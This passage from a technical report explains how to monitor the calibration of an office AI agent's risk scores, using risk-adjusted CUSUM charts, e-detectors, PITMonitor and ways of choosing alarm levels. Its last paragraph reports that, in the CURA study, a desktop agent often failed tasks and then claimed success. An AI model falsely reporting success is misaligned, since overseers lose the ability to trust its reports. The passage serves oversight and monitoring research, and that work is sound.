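The formula for W comes from research on monitoring heart surgery. Page's original chart, applied to deaths, would treat every operation as equally dangerous. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, gave each patient a probability of death, estimated before the operation. They used records of 6,994 operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998, in which 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. They fitted the risk model to the first two years and charted the other five.

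Estimated risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. With δ set to 2, a death added 0.67 to the chart for a patient in the lowest-risk group but only 0.26 for a much sicker patient. Survival subtracted 0.024 for the lowest-risk patient and 0.43 for the sicker one.

Without this adjustment, the charts led to two wrong conclusions. The trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, and an unadjusted chart for detecting improvement raised an alarm in March 1995. Near the end of 1994, an experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart raised an alarm for too many deaths. Both alarms disappeared after risk adjustment, because the trainees had been operating on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones.

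The adjusted result depends on the risk model, which is an estimate. Steiner and colleagues resampled the two years of reference data 1,000 times and recalculated the charts. The trainees' chart stayed within its limits even near the unfavourable end of the range, but the experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed its upper limit.

Risk adjustment also can't correct for what happens after the prediction. When a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over, and the records counted the case as the senior surgeon's. An agent's log would have the same flaw if people took over difficult tasks halfway through and the company left those tasks out of the agent's results.

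For the office agent, the risk score replaces the surgical estimate. Suppose the average score rises from 0.5% to 1.2% because the work has become riskier, and every score is still correct. A chart that kept p at 0.005 would climb by about 0.33 a day, faster than after a real doubling of the odds. The adjusted chart would keep drifting down, because the scores already predict the extra harm. It would not signal the rise in total harm, so the company must track that separately.

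All the office agent's unapproved actions score 0.02 or less, which makes the chart easy to approximate by hand. A harmful action adds between 0.67 and 0.69, and a harmless one subtracts roughly its own score. If we ignore resets, S is therefore about 0.69 times the number of harmful actions found, minus the number predicted.

Risk adjustment also helps when reviewers audit actions near the cut-off more often. Estimating the overall harm rate then requires weights, but the chart doesn't need them as long as the chance of an audit depends only on the score, because it compares each action's outcome with its own score. Heavier auditing near the cut-off does, however, make the chart more sensitive to changes there.

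### Four ways to lose calibration

A single multiplier describes scores that have become uniformly too low or too high. Scores can also become too extreme, with low ones too low and high ones too high. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, cover both patterns with a second parameter, γ (unrelated to the run length γ above). The probability under the alternative becomes

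g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

On the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds), this is a straight line in the score's log-odds, with slope γ and intercept ln δ. If both parameters equal 1, the score is calibrated. If only γ equals 1, the formula reduces to Steiner's chart. The increment is again the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with g in place of q, and the total resets in the same way. If several outcomes arrive together, such as a day's audits, the chart adds their increments before the reset.

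Franck and colleagues recommend four one-sided charts, each designed to detect one kind of departure from calibration. The last two columns give the true probability of harm for an action scored 2% and one scored 80% if that chart's alternative holds.

| Chart | Alternative | Scored 2% | Scored 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up | δ = 2, γ = 1 | 3.9% | 88.9% |
| Shift down | δ = 1/2, γ = 1 | 1.0% | 66.7% |
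| Scale down | δ = 1, γ = 1/2 | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Scale up | δ = 1, γ = 2 | 0.04% | 94.1% |

Shift up and scale down are the dangerous directions for a gate with a cut-off of 0.02. The downward shift also matters because, if the scores had always been double what they should have been, a doubling of the odds would only raise harm to the predicted level, and the shift-up chart would not signal. Steiner and colleagues ran a second chart for improvements partly for this reason.

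### Limits that follow the predictions

With a fixed alarm level, the false-alarm rate would change whenever the mix of scores changed. Franck and colleagues instead calculate a new limit at each time point by simulation:

1. Take the predicted probabilities of the actions that have just arrived, and draw several thousand sets of outcomes as if those predictions were right.
2. Convert each set into an increment, and add it to a total drawn at random from the previous round's simulated totals that stayed below the limit. Reset any negative result to zero.
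3. Set the limit so that only a chosen share α of the simulated totals exceed it.

The real chart raises an alarm if its total is above that limit. This keeps the conditional false-alarm rate constant. If the scores are calibrated and there has been no alarm so far, the probability of one at the next time point is always about α. The average run length is then about 1/α.

To test the method, Franck and colleagues drew predictions evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1 and set α to 1/200. With calibrated predictions, the average run length was between 205 and 234 time points, a little above the theoretical 200. They attribute the difference to the totals moving in discrete steps. After miscalibration, the average time to an alarm fell to between 14 and 43 time points, depending on the kind of error and the number of outcomes at each time point. These are the averages when that number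 was fixed:

| What changed | One outcome per time point | Three outcomes per time point |
|---|---|---|
| Odds doubled | 36.8 | 19.5 |
| Odds halved | 38.4 | 18.7 |
| Log-odds doubled | 43.1 | 18.0 |
| Log-odds halved | 28.2 | 16.3 |

Grouping outcomes in threes reduced the number of time points needed to detect a change, but not the number of outcomes. Detecting a doubling of the odds took about 37 outcomes when they were charted one at a time and about 59 when they were grouped in threes, partly because the same α then allows only one false alarm in 600 outcomes.

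The office agent's chart would be much slower than those in the simulation. When predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an average outcome provides about 20 times as much evidence of a doubling as an audit of an action scored 0.5%. Each simulated chart was also designed for exactly the error that occurred. The surgical chart's speed is in between, because deaths were more common than the agent's harmful actions. It ran for an average of about 9,600 patients before a false alarm and took an average of 215 to detect a doubling. A CUSUM of observed minus expected deaths, set to the same false-alarm rate, took 485.

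### A test with unfamiliar images

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small images. The network's raw confidence scores were far too extreme, so the chart's total rose without limit from the start. They therefore recalibrated the scores on 2,500 images and monitored the corrected probabilities. When training and recalibration had included every kind of image, the chart raised no alarm over 7,500 monitored images.

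A second run left birds and aeroplanes out of both training and recalibration. The first 3,500 monitored images contained neither, and the chart stayed below its limit. From image 3,501, half the images showed one or the other, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, after only about 16 bird or aeroplane images. An office agent's scoring model might similarly have to score payroll actions for the first time.

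The change in this run was unusually easy to detect. Franck and colleagues point out that new subjects would probably appear only now and then in practice, which could delay the alarm. The alarm limit was also a rough estimate. They set α to 1 in 100,000 and used 100,000 simulated totals, so only about one total lay beyond the limit at each step.

### Where the chart misleads

A chart designed for the wrong alternative can miss a loss of calibration. On the images with birds and aeroplanes, the shift-up and scale-down charts detected the loss, but the shift-down and scale-up charts missed it. Running all four charts protects against a wrong guess about direction, but it can raise the false-alarm rate up to fourfold unless the company makes each limit stricter.

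The size of the alternative also matters. With δ set to 2, the office chart drifts upwards only if the odds of harm are more than about 1.44 times what the scores imply. If the odds are 30% higher than implied, the total keeps drifting down and raises an alarm only after an unlucky run of harmful actions. Steiner and Woodall simulated an increase in deaths from 10% to 12.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. A hundred patients after the change, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds was above its limit in 12% of runs, and a chart designed for the actual increase would have been above its limit in 15%. A change that small is hard to detect quickly with any design.

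A change confined to one class of action can be diluted in the same way. If file transfers account for a fifth of predicted harm and their odds of causing harm double, total harm rises by only about 20%. A separate chart for transfers would drift upwards, but it would be based on fewer audits.

Standard values of γ can also be wrong for rare harms. A value of 1/2 suited the image classifier, whose scores covered the whole range. For the office agent, it would mean that actions scored 0.5% do harm 6.6% of the time. A value of 0.87 already doubles the odds of harm at that score. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* tracks the whole relation between score and outcome, so its users don't have to choose one departure in advance.

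**Dependent outcomes.** Suppose a faulty template sends the same wrong attachment to many clients, and reviewers happen to audit five of these emails in a day. The chart adds about 3.4, even though all five errors come from one mistake. The simulated limits assume that outcomes are independent and the scores are right, in which case five or more harmful actions among 100 audits would occur on only about one day in 6,000. When mistakes cluster, such days are more common, and so are false alarms.

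The company could count each incident once, but it would then need a predicted probability for incidents, because the existing scores apply only to single actions. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a more general solution by Lai, who extended the CUSUM to dependent data and proved it asymptotically optimal under certain conditions. Lai's version uses the probability of each outcome given all the earlier ones, so the company would have to model how its agent's mistakes cluster.

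Drift-detection software often includes the CUSUM under the name Page–Hinkley test. Franck and colleagues note that these versions usually compare each observation with the average of all observations so far, including the current one. Factories instead use a target or an average fixed in advance. A running average can miss slow drift, as can any reference that is updated with new data.

Suppose the office agent's harm rate rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over a year, while its scores stay the same. A chart designed to detect a doubling starts to drift upwards after about eleven weeks if its reference is frozen at 0.5%, but only after more than nine months if its reference is the average of all audits so far. By the end of the year, the harm rate has tripled but is only 1.5 times the running average.

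Steiner and colleagues made the same objection to the earlier surgical chart in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, which adjusts each patient's estimated chance of survival for recent performance. They accept that updating helps when the first estimate was poor, but warn that small, gradual changes may then go undetected. The office company would have the same problem if it kept refitting its risk scores to recent outcomes and charted only the refitted scores. It can avoid this by also running the chart on the scores from the approved version.

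## Tests that stay valid however often the log is checked

Suppose the office company skips the control chart and runs an ordinary test every evening on that day's 100 audits. If the true harm rate is 0.5%, reviewers find three or more harmful actions on only 1.4% of days, so the company treats three or more as an alarm. Even if the rate stays at 0.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 35% within a month and 99% within a year.

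Testing all the audits so far, instead of one day's, only postpones the false alarm. An ordinary test divides the gap between observed and expected rates by its standard error and raises an alarm if the ratio passes a fixed value, such as 1.64 for a 5% test. Once the log has grown a hundredfold, the old audits have almost no influence on that ratio, so the test has close to a new, independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The same thing happens each time the log grows another hundredfold, so a log that keeps growing eventually produces a false alarm.

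Statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) notes that Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. It also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. The rolling z-test in Li's experiments failed for the same reason.

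One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried a scheme in which check number i gets a share of 6/(π²i²), so the shares add up to one. If the company allows a 5% total chance of error, the check on day 365 is allowed about one chance in 4.4 million. The scheme is valid but inefficient, because it treats each check as if it used new data, when consecutive checks use nearly the same data. In their simulations, it gave looser bounds than a betting-based method at every sample size they tried.

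### A bet against the harm rate

The betting method treats a claim about the log as a bookmaker's odds. Take the claim that the harm rate is at most r. A sceptic starts with $1 and, before each audit, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and the sceptic's capital is then multiplied by

L = 1 + λ(y/r − 1).

If the claim is true, L averages at most 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make money, however they choose their stakes or decide when to stop. Large capital is therefore evidence against the claim. The capital is an e-process, which is a non-negative quantity whose expected value, if the claim is true, is at most 1 no matter when someone stops to look.

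With r = 0.005 and λ = 0.005, a harmless outcome multiplies the capital by 0.995 and a harmful one by 1.995. After 60 harmless audits, $1 has shrunk to $0.74. A harmful action then raises it to $1.48, and 40 more harmless ones bring it down to $1.21. If the true rate is 1%, the capital grows fastest at almost exactly this stake.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the sceptic rich. If the claim is true, then

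P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the sceptic stops on reaching 1/α, and does so with probability p, the expected capital is at least p/α. It can't exceed 1, so p is at most α. If the company raises an alarm at $20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the monitor runs, whether someone checks once a year or after every audit. For the stake above, it is about 4%, because the capital jumps past $20 instead of landing on it.

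The argument requires only that, given everything logged so far, the next audited action has at most an r chance of doing harm, so the audits don't have to be independent. Clustered mistakes, such as those from a faulty template, can break this condition by raising the actual rate of harm above r for a while. The 5% guarantee then no longer applies.

The company can also bet against the claim that no action is more dangerous than its risk score implies. A valid way to do this is to multiply the capital after each audit by e^W, where W is the CUSUM's increment for that audit. The logarithm of the capital is then the CUSUM's running sum without the reset.

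### From a test to a detector

Without a reset, the bet is as slow to respond to a late change as the plain sum. It reaches $20 after about 17 days on average if the harm rate is 1% from the first day, but takes about ten months if the rate doubles to 1% after a year at 0.5%. The bet tests whether the claim has held since monitoring began, while the company usually wants a detector, which looks for a recent change.

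Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, build one by opening a new $1 bet before every audit and keeping the old ones running. The total M starts at zero and follows

M = L × (previous M + 1).

This is called the e-SR procedure, after the Shiryaev–Roberts chart. The example below applies it to the same 503 audits that illustrated the CUSUM, alongside a single bet opened at the start.

| Audits | Outcomes | Single bet | Total of all bets |
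|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 60 harmless | 0.74 | 52 |
| 61 | 1 harmful | 1.48 | 105 |
| 62–101 | 40 harmless | 1.21 | 122 |
| 102 | 1 harmful | 2.41 | 246 |
| 103–252 | 150 harmless | 1.14 | 221 |
| 253 | 1 harmful | 2.27 | 443 |
| 254–503 | 250 harmless | 0.65 | 269 |

By the end the sceptic has put in $503 and holds $269, which is no evidence of a change.

An e-detector is any non-negative running total whose expected value, whenever someone stops, is at most the expected number of observations up to that point. The e-SR total qualifies because each observation adds one dollar and no bet is expected to gain. If the company raises an alarm when the total M reaches 1/α, the expected value of M at the alarm is at least 1/α. The expected number of observations by then is at least as large, so the average run length is at least 1/α. The company therefore knows, without running a simulation, that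 an alarm level of 10,000 gives an average of at least 10,000 audits, or 100 days, between false alarms.

A CUSUM version keeps only the best bet: M = L × max(previous M, 1). The level 1/α is valid for it too but can be far too strict. For the office agent, a level of 10,000 would give a false alarm about once in 200 years and take about six weeks to detect a doubling. Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR if the company cannot reliably work out a lower level.

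Results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team illustrate the difference between e-SR and the CUSUM version. The claim being tested was that the team loses by at least one point per game on average, and the only other assumption was that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, about 12 seasons, e-SR raised an alarm in March 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team. The CUSUM version, at the same alarm level, raised one in February 2016.

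The sceptic doesn't have to know how large the change will be. They can split each dollar among several stakes, some suited to a small increase and some to a large one. This keeps the guarantee because an average of valid bets is valid, but the guarantee is lost if the sceptic instead picks whichever stake did best in hindsight. The basketball detector used 190 stakes.

All of these bets need a fixed limit r, and the company's reference rate is only an estimate. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove that requirement in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. Their detector bets against every possible constant distribution of outcomes and uses the smallest total, so it raises an alarm only when no constant distribution fits the log. It keeps the guarantee on average run length, and the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m divided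 by the alarm level. At a level of 10,000, that is at most 10% over ten days. But the proofs of fast detection assume a long stable stretch before the change, and the detector also raises alarms when outcomes improve.

### Ignoring harmless changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas test only whether a measure of loss has risen by more than the operator is willing to tolerate, whereas many drift tests raise an alarm at any change in the data, including harmless ones. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, contain the true value at every moment. An ordinary 95% interval has guaranteed coverage only for a sample size fixed in advance. An analyst can build a confidence sequence by running a separate bet against every candidate value and dropping each candidate whose bet reaches 1/α.

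Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the model's loss in the reference data.
2. After each new label, or each batch, update a lower bound on the average loss since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The two bounds split the permitted error, for example 2.5% each. The loss must lie within known limits, and at least some true labels must arrive, even if late. With a suitable bound, the test stays valid even if the deployed data keep drifting, as long as observations are independent.

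In one experiment, a small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, and the monitor tested for a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Across 50 runs for each distortion, only shifted digits were consistently harmful, although they look the least damaged to a person. In a second experiment, the network gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor allowed a drop of five percentage points in the share of sets that contained the right label. Only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused a harmful drop.

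Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested conformal martingales, which accumulate evidence that the data are no longer exchangeable, meaning that their order has started to matter. The martingales behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful. The evidence could even shrink after a while, as the shifted data became typical.

For the office agent, the average harm rate since deployment is slow to reflect a later increase. With 15 harmful actions in 3,000 reference audits, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.82%. If the rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% after 90 days, the average takes another 160 days to pass that bound, even with no random error and no tolerance. Lorden's remedy is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The average number of observations before a false alarm is then at least one divided by each test's permitted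 false-alarm probability.

A tolerance also helps because, with enough audits, any test for an exact match will eventually reject scores that are slightly but harmlessly off. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) therefore recommends building in a tolerance and, where overcautious scores do no harm, testing in one direction only. For the office gate, that means rejecting only scores that are too low.

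### Watching the whole calibration

PITMonitor, the method in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tests for any change in how predictions relate to outcomes. For each outcome, it calculates the share of predicted probability at or below that outcome. If the predictions are calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests only whether their distribution stays the same over time, so it needs no reference period and doesn't flag a model that has been wrong in the same way from the start.

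The monitor ranks each new share among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor scales the ranks to between 0 and 1, keeps a histogram of them, and bets that new ranks will fall where past ones have concentrated.

It also opens a new bet at every observation, but the bet that starts at observation τ gets only 1/(τ(τ + 1)) dollars. These amounts add up to one dollar over an unlimited future, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stricter guarantee than a long average run length. The shrinking bets make later changes harder to detect. With a 5% limit, a bet opened at the first observation must grow 40-fold to raise an alarm by itself, while one opened after a year of 100 audits a day must grow about 27-billion-fold.

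The experiments used a neural network that predicted a number, and 10,000 simulated streams with 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after it. The main rival was ADWIN, a common detector that compares older and newer parts of a window of adjustable length. These were the average delays, in observations:

| Drift | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, all inputs | 189 | 27 |
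| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit, and eventually detected the drift in nearly all the others. Local drift took a long time to detect because its first step affected only a small region of inputs, so most observations still looked normal. The estimated change point was off by about 1 observation for sudden drift and 7 for gradual drift, but by 1,839 for local drift, because the method tends to pick out the strongest phase.

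ADWIN was faster in every case and had fewer false alarms, at 0.9%. But its guarantee covers only one window at a time, and 2,500 observations are just 25 days of office audits, so the 0.9% is weak evidence about a monitor meant to run for years. With default settings, the Page–Hinkley test, the software version of the CUSUM, raised false alarms in 99.6% of streams.

PITMonitor would suit the office agent less well than the CUSUM. The agent's outcomes are labeled yes or no, so the company would have to spread tied values at random, and if a 0.5% harm rate doubled, the change would affect little more than the top one of the histogram's 100 bins. The histogram also adapts slowly after a long stable period, and the signal fades as outcomes from after the change fill the record. The guarantee assumes that the shares are independent and keep the same distribution until the change, so ordinary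 seasonal variation could cause extra false alarms. Improvements can also trigger an alarm, so someone has to check the histogram afterward to see which way the calibration moved.

### A few true labels and many cheap ones

Human labels limit the speed of all these methods. A language model could cheaply judge the 900 unapproved actions a day that the office reviewers don't audit. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label. In its simplest form, their estimate of the harm rate is

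judge's rate on unaudited actions + (reviewers' rate − judge's rate on audited actions).

Suppose that over 20 days the judge flags 1.5% of the 18,000 unaudited actions. On the 2,000 audited actions it flags 1.6%, while reviewers find harm in 0.6%. The judge's rate on the audited actions is one percentage point too high, and subtracting that point from 1.5% gives a corrected estimate of 0.5%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the audits measure the judge's error. If the supplier makes the judge stricter, its rates rise on both sets of actions, and the subtraction corrects for that. Stricter human reviewers would still distort the estimate.

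The estimate replaces the plain average in Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure, so the alarm rule and its guarantee still apply. The audited and unaudited actions must come from the same population, and some true labels must arrive at every step. A weight controls how much the estimate relies on the judge, and the monitor may adjust that weight using only past data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model answering questions, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. From step 200 they mixed in questions that the model couldn't answer, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the labels-only method. The quality of the judge made a larger difference. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the combined method raised the alarm at about step 450, a delay of about 170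 steps compared with about 250 for the labels-only method.

The gain was similar for a classifier tested on increasingly noisy photographs. Its average error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the combined method and 800 with true labels alone. The main experiments allowed a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Allowing only 5% would make both methods slower.

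### Monitoring without labels

In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues proposed a monitor that needs no labels after deployment. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods fill in the missing labels from the model's predictions, and their false-alarm guarantees depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. These methods also tend to need many observations. A related label-free method by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm in the test with noisy photographs.

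With a safety gate, the company is largely trying to find out whether this assumption holds. When the company opens a shared folder to clients, for instance, saving a draft there becomes harmful, but the agent's actions and scores look the same as before, so no monitor without labels can detect the change. Label-free monitoring can still give an early hint when the mix of actions shifts, and the company could then audit more of the unfamiliar actions.

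### Choosing between an e-detector and a CUSUM

A guarantee that needs no tuning slows detection, but less than one might expect. Shin and colleagues simulated coin flips whose chance of heads rose from 50% to 60%, with a target average run length of 500. A CUSUM given the new rate, with its alarm level set exactly by simulation, had a worst average delay of 91 flips. A likelihood-ratio chart that had to estimate the new rate took 124. The e-SR detector, given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new rate and using the untuned alarm level of 500, had a worst average delay between those two. It was faster than the CUSUM for changes close to flip 500, which fits the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure's advantage for late changes.

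The gap is also modest for the office agent. An e-SR detector with an alarm level of 10,000 has an average run length of about 12,600 audits if the harm rate is exactly 0.5%. If the rate doubles just as monitoring begins, the detector catches it in about 13 or 14 days. A CUSUM tuned to the same run length takes about 11 days in its worst case.

The CUSUM is usually the better choice when labels are yes-or-no and every action has a score. The company can simulate outcomes from the scores, set the alarm level accurately and save those two or three days. If some scores are higher than the true risk, false alarms become rarer.

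The e-detector is better when the company can state a limit but can't simulate the process. Suppose reviewers grade harm from 0 for none to 1 for a lost client, and the company wants the average grade to stay below 0.005. Many trivial mistakes or a few disasters could produce the same average, and each pattern would need a different CUSUM level. The bet 1 + λ(y/r − 1) works for any grades between 0 and 1, so the e-SR level of 10,000 remains valid for every pattern, even if the pattern changes from week to week, as long as the expected grade never exceeds the limit.

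## Choosing the alarm rate

Both kinds of monitor raise an alarm when a running total reaches a set level. Before choosing that level, the company has to decide whether it wants a long average wait between false alarms or a small chance of ever having one. The second option delays real alarms far more.

### What each limit promises

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) sets out three common limits. All of them describe how a monitor behaves when nothing has changed.

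- A minimum average run length.
- A maximum chance of a false alarm by a chosen date.
- A maximum chance of ever giving a false alarm. This is the strictest, and a monitor that meets it has an infinite average run length.

A monitor with a long average run length, meaning a long average wait before a false alarm, can still give a false alarm early. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000 each day, independently of other days, the average run length is 1,000 days, but the chance of a false alarm in the first year is 31%. If the monitor runs indefinitely, it is certain to give one eventually.

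The average also doesn't determine how the false alarms are spread. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) gives the extreme example of a monitor with a 99% chance of raising a false alarm at the first observation. Otherwise, its average wait is at least 100 times the target. The overall average meets the target, but the monitor is useless in 99% of deployments. Cao therefore requires the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations to be at most m/A, for every m, and shows that the e-SR detector with alarm level A meets this requirement. With A at 100,000, the chance is at most 3% over the first 30 days of office audits.

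The company could instead fix the false-alarm rate at each check, as Franck and colleagues do with their simulated limits. It then has to define what counts as a check. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors that read a language model's internal activity while the model works as an agent. If a task has ten independent checks, a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per task, and the reviewers' workload depends on the rate per task.

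A limit on the chance of any false alarm within a moving window may be the easiest to explain to the people who answer the alarms. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, use this kind of limit, with a window such as 30 days. They simulate many windows without a change, record the most extreme test result in each, and set the cut-off so that only the permitted share of windows crosses it. In their simulations, running an unadjusted 5% test every day gave far too many false alarms over 14 days, and dividing the permitted error by the number of days was too strict.

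None of these limits determines how likely a particular alarm is to be real. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a monitor with a finite average run length always raises an alarm eventually, even if nothing has changed. To estimate how likely an alarm is to be real, the company also needs to know how often real changes happen. If they happen every two years on average, and false alarms every 1,000 days, about 58% of alarms are real.

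In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev built the frequency of changes into the alarm rule. The user assumes a frequency, updates the probability after each observation that a change has already happened, and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. The chance that the alarm is false is then at most 5% (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*), but this depends on the assumed frequency.

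### From run length to alarm level

Suppose the company accepts an average of one false alarm per 100,000 reviewed actions, or one every 1,000 days at 100 reviews a day. It needs an alarm level h that gives this rate for its CUSUM, which is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of harm.

Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound of e^h on the average run length. The company can therefore ensure an average run length of at least 100,000 by setting h to ln(100,000), or about 11.5, without running simulations.

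A closer approximation, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests, uses the chart's average movement per audit. For actions scored 0.5%, the total falls by I₀ = 0.00152 per audit before the change, if we ignore resets, and rises by I₁ = 0.00191 after it. Then

average run length ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/I₀

average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h))/I₁.

The delay formula assumes that the total is at zero when the change begins, which is the worst case. With h at 11.5, the delay is about 5,500 reviewed actions, or 55 days. But the run length at that level is about 66 million reviewed actions, or 1,800 years, so the company would be accepting a longer delay in return for far more protection against false alarms than it wanted. The bound is loose because it treats every audit as a separate chance of a false alarm, although neighbouring audits are mostly part of the same rise in the total.

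According to the approximation, an h of about 5.1 is enough for a run length of 100,000. This reduces the delay to about 2,130 reviewed actions, or 21 days. After the rate of harmful actions doubles, the agent takes about five extra harmful actions a day, so the lower h prevents about 170 of them.

Both formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which the total jumps past the level. The overshoot is substantial here because each harmful action adds almost 0.7. A calculation that allows for it gives a run length of about 130,000 at h = 5.1, and an h of about 4.85 would be enough for a run length of 100,000. Real scores also differ from action to action. The company should use the formulas to find a starting value for h and then choose the final value by simulating outcomes from its own scores.

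The same formulas can be used to compare the different promises:

| Limit on false alarms | Level h | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 days on average, by the safe bound | 11.5 | 55 days |
| One in 1,000 days on average, by the approximation | 5.1 | 21 days |
| 5% chance in the first year | 7.0 | 31 days |
| 5% chance ever | Rises with time | About 126 days, for a change after one year |

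The last row assumes a monitor that, like PITMonitor, assigns later bets ever smaller shares of the permitted error. How long such a monitor must take to detect late changes is still an open question, according to *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*. An agent's scores may drift at any time during its years of service, so a limit on the run length, or on the chance of a false alarm per year, suits the office company better.

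### Weighing false alarms against delay

The target run length of 1,000 days needs a justification, and review capacity sets a minimum. If an inquiry takes two people one week each, and the company can spare ten person-days a year for false alarms, it can handle one false alarm a year. The run length must then be at least 365 days, or 36,500 audits.

Costs may justify a longer wait. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, D the cost of the extra harm per day of delay, r the chance per day that a real change begins, and g the evidence gained per day after a change, which is 100 × 0.00191, or 0.19. Raising the run length R by 1% saves 1% of C/R a day in false alarms. It also adds 0.01/g days to each delay, because delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, and this costs 1% of rD/g a day. The two balance when

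R = Cg/(rD).

Suppose a false alarm costs $15,000, each harmful action costs $400, and real changes come every two years. The extra harm then costs about $2,000 a day, and R is about 1,050 days, close to the target in the example.

These inputs are guesses, but the delay is not very sensitive to them. If harm costs twice as much as assumed, the best run length halves, but the delay shrinks by only 3.6 days. A company that misjudges its costs by a factor of two will therefore lose little. A level that is wrong by a factor of 100, as with the safe bound, is a greater concern.

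The calculation assumes that every day of delay does the same amount of harm, but some harm compounds, for example when other staff copy the agent's wrong figures into their own documents. Halme and Koivunen describe H. Vincent Poor's version of the CUSUM for this case, which treats each further observation of delay as β times as harmful as the one before. This version adds ln β to the chart's total at every observation. If harm grows by 5% a day, the office chart would add about 0.0005 per audit, which cancels a third of its normal downward drift. It would therefore need a higher alarm level to keep the same run length.

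### What more reviewing buys

If reviewers checked all 1,000 unapproved actions every day, 2,130 reviewed actions would take about two days instead of 21. But false alarms would come ten times as often, because 100,000 reviewed actions would pass in 100 days. To keep false alarms 1,000 days apart, the company would need a run length of a million reviewed actions, which would raise h to about 7.3 and the delay to 3.3 days.

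The alarm would come 18 days earlier and prevent about 90 harmful actions per real change. In the two years between changes, reviewers would check about 650,000 more actions. They would also find and repair individual mistakes, which may be worth more than the earlier alarm.

Reviewing in bursts could reduce the number of reviews needed. Cao analyses a rule that reviews every action while recent evidence looks suspicious, then pauses for a set number of actions. For large alarm levels, any rule that decides when to review from past labels alone has a worst-case delay of at least roughly the delay under full review plus 1/b actions, where b is the share of actions reviewed in normal times. With b at 10%, this minimum is only about ten actions longer than the delay under full review, which leaves room for a large gain. It is not known whether any such rule achieves this minimum.

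A company can also use changes in the inputs to decide when to review more, but those changes alone should not raise the alarm. In Cao's test of an income-prediction model trained on Californian data, the inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, D.C. and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in D.C. and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Triggering reviews this way can also take a lot of work, and harmless shifts led to requests for almost every label.

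### Many charts at once

A single chart for the whole agent dilutes a change confined to one class of action. If the audits and the predicted harm were split evenly among ten classes, and the odds of harm doubled in one of them, the single chart would take about 450 days on average to raise an alarm.

Agent monitors show the same dilution. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a CUSUM that monitors an agent operating a desktop computer by adding up signs of trouble, such as repeated changes of plan and unfamiliar screens. With a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of successful tasks, it caught 42.3% of failures overall. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in browser tasks, and none in document or media-player tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and then claim success.

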